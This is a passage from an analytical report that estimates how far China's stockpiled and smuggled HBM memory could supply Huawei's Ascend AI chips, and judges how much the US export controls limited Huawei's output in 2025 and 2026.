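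A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, a newer generation than the memory in the 910C, cost several hundred dollars in China a year earlier and now cost about $4,000. An AI chip typically needs six to eight stacks, so the memory alone would cost $24,000 to $32,000, according to 한 (2026), *"삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장*, in the South Korean business daily Financial News. Prices like these explain why smugglers would accept heavy losses. If a stack cost them $500 and three out of four broke, each working stack would still cost them only $2,000.

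Huawei's own customers are reportedly the main buyers of the smuggled memory. Huawei has told some of them that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will rely on Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. This would pass the cost and legal risk of buying HBM to the customers. Accounts of the article differ on how much Korean memory the chip will use. Stan writes "largely", while 한 writes that it will make up a substantial share. Relying on Korean memory would mean that Huawei's own-brand HBM, which Downing described, is not enough for its plans.

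On this route, Samsung and SK hynix would be selling to a chip designer, not Huawei. Both say they follow the export rules. But a supplier ought to question a company that orders top-grade memory for a processor with no obvious market. The public reports do not say whether either manufacturer did.

TechRadar, which Stan quotes, criticised The Information's article for relying on unnamed dealers. It also noted that the article identified no companies, mentioned no seizures and gave no figures for how many stacks were shipped or broken. This is a serious weakness. A broker benefits from talking up the price, and a rise to $4,000 could reflect the worldwide HBM shortage as much as anything specific to China. The Information itself said the full extent of the smuggling was unclear. Its interviews with Huawei customers are more valuable, since buyers have less reason than dealers to exaggerate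 the trade. The article makes it likely that some HBM still enters China this way, but gives no basis for estimating how much.

The article also cannot explain the memory in the 910C, because it concerns HBM3E and a chip that Huawei has yet to release. TechInsights found HBM2E in the 910C chips it had obtained by August 2025. The 2024 purchases are the most likely source of that memory, and the alleged Faraday shipments are a possible smaller one.

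### Official action

In February 2026, Grunewald and Akula urged BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly supplied HBM in lightly assembled packages, and to punish any that had. They also wanted Congress to raise the agency's budget by 60 percent, to $303 million, and to pay rewards to whistleblowers. Rewards could help because the best evidence of who sold the memory is in company records that outsiders can't see.

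Taiwan added 601 organisations, including Huawei and SMIC, to its export control list in June 2025, and Taiwanese firms now need a permit to supply them, TrendForce (2025) reports. The measure was not a response to the Faraday allegation, and it does little to stop a seller who conceals the final buyer.

US prosecutors have pursued smugglers of complete AI processors. The US Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly labelled processors as generic computer parts and shipped, or tried to ship, them to China and Hong Kong. The case did not involve loose HBM.

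The closest precedent for Samsung and SK hynix is TSMC. After its dies turned up in a Huawei product in 2024, the US government opened an investigation and ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to Chinese customers. Han writes that The Information suggested the two memory makers could face similar scrutiny if their products keep appearing in Chinese AI chips, even if they never sold to China directly.

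## How many Ascend chips the stockpiled memory could supply

At eight stacks per Ascend 910C, the estimated 13 million stacks of foreign HBM would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, the figure Patel and colleagues give. But that figure counts all the foreign HBM China had procured, and Huawei had already used much of it by the time they published in September 2025. How long the rest would last depends on how many chips Huawei had built.

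### Stacks used and stacks left

Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend units in 2024, mostly 910Bs. For 2025 they forecast 805,000, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. The sum below is this report's own calculation from those figures, not a SemiAnalysis result. It counts every unit other than a 910C as a 910B with four stacks.

- 2024: 507,000 × 4 = 2.0 million stacks
- 2025, 910B: 152,000 × 4 = 0.6 million stacks
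- 2025, 910C: 653,000 × 8 = 5.2 million stacks

Huawei would have used about 7.9 million stacks by the end of 2025. That leaves 5.1 million, enough for another 640,000 910Cs, nearly as many as it would have made in all of 2025.

Yet Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year. They also wrote that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 with enough memory for all its logic dies. The extra 370,000 chips would have needed at most 3 million stacks, fewer than the calculation leaves unused. So either some of the 13 million stacks were not available to Huawei, or the stockpile was smaller.

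The output total is probably about right, since the market research firm IDC counted around 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). The split between models is less certain. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. That implies some 300,000 in 2025, less than half the SemiAnalysis figure. If Bloomberg's sources were right, Huawei used 1.4 million fewer stacks than calculated, and even more memory is unaccounted for.

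Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" built from the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, that makes at least 384,000 910Cs. This figure is compatible with both estimates because it includes chips from 2026 and leaves out any sold in smaller servers.

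### Where the other five million stacks may have gone

Apart from Huawei, the most obvious users of the stockpiled memory are other Chinese chip designers. According to IDC data reported by Khaleej Times, Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million AI cards in 2025, about 840,000 of them from companies other than Huawei. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the Beijing designer Cambricon shipped 116,000 each. Cards carry different amounts of memory, and some may have no HBM. But if the cards from Huawei's rivals had averaged four HBM stacks each, they would have used about 3.4 million stacks.

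Packaging losses could account for much of the rest. When packaging a processor with its memory fails, the memory stacks may be lost along with the logic dies. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages work. At that rate, making working chips that contain 7.9 million stacks would have used up 9.8 million.

Unsold inventory is a weaker explanation, because Huawei would have needed about 640,000 finished 910Cs in warehouses to account for 5.1 million stacks, while its customers were short of chips. Some memory is always in half-finished packages, but probably not that much.

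The stockpile estimate may also be too high, since SemiAnalysis has not explained how it counted. The table shows how the number of Ascend chips changes with each assumption.

| Assumption | Stacks left at end of 2025 (million) | 910Cs they could complete |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei got all 13 million and lost none | 5.1 | 640,000 |
| Huawei got 80 percent | 2.5 | 320,000 |
| Huawei got 60 percent | 0 | 0 |
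| Packaging ruined 20 percent | 3.2 | 320,000 |
| Huawei got 80 percent and packaging ruined 20 percent | 0.6 | 60,000 |
| The stockpile was 10 million | 2.1 | 270,000 |
| Only 300,000 of the 2025 units were 910Cs | 6.6 | 820,000 |
| The 2024 chips used memory from outside the 13 million | 7.2 | 900,000 |

The SemiAnalysis forecast therefore holds under either of two plausible assumptions. Huawei would have run out at the end of 2025 if it had received about 60 percent of the stacks and lost none, or if it had received about 76 percent and lost a fifth in packaging.

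Epoch AI made a similar calculation in 2026. It assumed that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei and that a fifth of packages failed, then subtracted the memory for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs. That left 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. The table shows only 60,000 under the same two assumptions because the SemiAnalysis output figures include about 660,000 910Bs over two full years, while Epoch AI starts its count in late 2024. Which figure is right depends on whether the 13 million includes memory that Huawei had used by the middle of 2024, and SemiAnalysis gives no starting date for that total.

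Epoch AI then raises its estimate by 150,000 chips to 430,000, reasoning that memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's 910Cs and so spared part of the stockpile. The increase is doubtful. Epoch AI derives it from unusual revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, or $240 for a 16-gigabyte stack. At that price, CoAsia's revenue jump of about $235 million in early 2025 would pay for about a million stacks, enough to complete roughly 80,000 910Cs after Epoch AI's own deductions for other buyers and packaging losses. Adding Faraday's revenue would count the same memory twice, because CoAsia allegedly sold it to Faraday. Epoch AI also assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, but TechInsights found HBM2E in the 910C. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and says readers should treat it as a scenario.

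### Why memory was expected to be the limit

Huawei had plenty of logic dies. Patel and colleagues estimate that it obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC, each usable in a 910B or as half of a 910C. The chip output they give for 2024 and 2025 combined would require only about 2 million dies. They expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026, but they also expected SMIC to be able to take over by then.

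SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes was due to reach at least 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. According to Epoch AI, a 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, so roughly 80 fit on a wafer. Each 910C uses two dies. If SMIC gave Huawei 20,000 wafers a month and only one die in four worked, Huawei could build 2.4 million 910Cs a year. Patel and colleagues were more optimistic about yields and thought the supply of logic dies could support over 5 million in 2026.

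They also point to trade talks with the United States, in which China asked for relaxed controls on HBM but not for restored access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

Some evidence points the other way. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make at most 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, far fewer than SMIC could supply by SemiAnalysis's figures. Huawei may have ordered only as many dies as it had memory for. But SMIC may have had more trouble with large dies than Patel and colleagues allowed for. The dies in the newer Ascend 950 are only about 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yields at SMIC.

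### Forecasts for 2026 and the likely outcome

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to depend on CXMT once its foreign memory ran out. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and concluded that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends than in 2025.

Huawei's reported target of 600,000 910Cs would require 4.8 million stacks. The company presumably knew how much memory it had, so the target suggests that it still had a few million stacks or expected to get them. But Bloomberg's sources described a plan, and Huawei has since moved much of its production to other chips.

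No public count of 2026 output exists yet. The most detailed estimate is from Epoch AI, whose median is 1.5 million Ascend units:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably do not use HBM
- 430,000 910Cs with memory from the stockpile
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. The report is better evidence for the total than for the individual figures, which are rougher.

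Epoch AI's estimate implies that total output nearly doubled, but half of the chips use slower memory that isn't affected by the HBM shortage. Only 750,000 contain HBM, slightly fewer than the 805,000 in the SemiAnalysis forecast for 2025. If Epoch AI's estimate is correct, Patel and colleagues were right that output of chips with HBM would fall, but they expected a much steeper fall.

Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check. In May, Arámburo of Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with most of the orders for the 950PR. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gives prices at the start of the year of roughly 60,000 yuan for a 950PR and 90,000 for a 910C board. At those prices, Epoch AI's numbers for the two chips come to about $12.5 billion,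 close to Huawei's forecast. Adding 320,000 950DTs would put the total well above that forecast, since they would bring in at least $8 billion more even at the prices Huawei quoted before it raised them in the summer.

The $12 billion covered only orders Huawei had received by May, and the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter. Still, 320,000 looks high for a chip that arrived so late. The first computing cluster to use it began operating only in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

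The 910C was still on sale in September 2026, when Reuters reported that a board cost more than 110,000 yuan. This fits Epoch AI's view that the stockpile lasted into 2026, although dealers could have been selling chips made earlier.

### Old memory and new chips

Stockpiled HBM2E is of little use in the Ascend 950 series. The 950PR does not need it. The 950DT uses four HBM stacks, and its full version has 144 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, so each stack must hold 36 gigabytes and deliver about 1,000 GB/s. A stockpiled stack holds 16 gigabytes and delivers about 400 GB/s. Even the smaller 96-gigabyte version, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to make first, needs 24 gigabytes per stack at the same speed as the full version.

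Whatever HBM2E remains can thus go into more 910Cs, or perhaps into other companies' older designs. Huawei needs a different source for the 950DT.

### CXMT's slow start

CXMT was supposed to be that source. By early 2026, its HBM3 had slipped to the second half of the year, according to Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In August, Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* said that CXMT had begun making the more advanced HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand production in 2027. T-Head and Cambricon were testing the HBM3E.

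Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix, according to two people familiar with CXMT's plans. At a 25 percent yield, CXMT needs almost three times as much material as SK hynix for each good part. One of the sources said the memory performed more like HBM3 and would cost more than foreign HBM3E. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months.

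This makes the forecast of 2 million stacks in 2026 look far too high. As late as 25 November, Downing wrote that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips with Chinese memory now looks optimistic too. Those chips would need at least 960,000 working stacks from CXMT and a smaller manufacturer, XMC.

To allow for a slow start at CXMT, Epoch AI treated SemiAnalysis's estimate of 30,000 HBM wafers a month in 2026 as the rate CXMT would reach at the end of the year, and added five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. These adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's chip output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. They did not account for the possibility that CXMT would still be preparing for limited HBM3E production in late October.

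### The memory with Huawei's name on it

Huawei calls the memory in the 950DT HiZQ 2.0 and the memory in the 950PR HiBL 1.0. It has not said where or how either is made, as Reuters noted in September.

CXMT or XMC could be supplying small batches. According to Wccftech, the assembly firm JCET showed HBM3E packaging technology at a Chinese trade fair in 2026, with a target of 960 GB/s per stack. Four such stacks would come close to the 950DT's bandwidth, but no public evidence connects JCET's work with Huawei's chip. Huawei could also be using foreign dies or whole foreign stacks. If it is shipping the 950DT in quantity while Chinese manufacturers have no volume production, foreign memory is the more likely explanation.

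Huawei is also doing its own HBM research. In February 2027 it is due to present a design with data connections twice as dense as those in the HBM that Samsung and SK hynix mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). It is unknown how close the design is to production.

### Did the controls work?

Huawei appears to be short of HBM. It sells a chip with half the 910C's memory bandwidth as its main product. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said capacity was too tight to meet demand even within China, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *中國輝達？* (2026). Huawei also cut the size of its planned Ascend 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts attributed partly to a shortage of HBM. Reuters reported that Chinese chipmakers buying on the grey market typically pay several times the price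 abroad.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips will provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. It concludes that the US controls have slowed Huawei and raised its costs without halting its progress. The HBM rule accounts for only part of this effect, because the controls on chipmaking equipment also limit the performance of each Ascend chip.

Patel and colleagues overstate the effect of the rule when they suggest that, with enough memory, Huawei would have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. Five million 910Cs would need 40 million stacks of HBM, three times the stockpile, and HBM is scarce worldwide. Without controls, Huawei would have had more memory, but it would have had to outbid Nvidia and others for it.

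The opposing view is that the United States lost much of the rule's benefit by letting buyers anticipate it. Patel and colleagues also make this argument, blaming the government and the press for "telecasting the restrictions for many months". Huawei's estimated 2025 output contained 5.8 million memory stacks. At that rate, a stockpile of 13 million would last a little over two years if Huawei got them all and wasted none, or about 17 months with Epoch AI's allowances for other buyers and packaging losses.

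Without the 7 million stacks Samsung allegedly shipped around the deadline, Huawei would have run out between April and September 2025, depending on the same allowances, and could not have built many of the 910Cs it sold that year. The warning probably delayed the shortage by about a year.

The two readings therefore apply to different periods. The controls did little to limit Huawei's memory supply in early 2025, when it was still drawing on the stockpile, but limited it considerably more in 2026. Their effect may fade again as Chinese production grows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese manufacturers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. By then, Huawei's weaker processors would account for nearly as much of the gap in computing power as its memory shortage.
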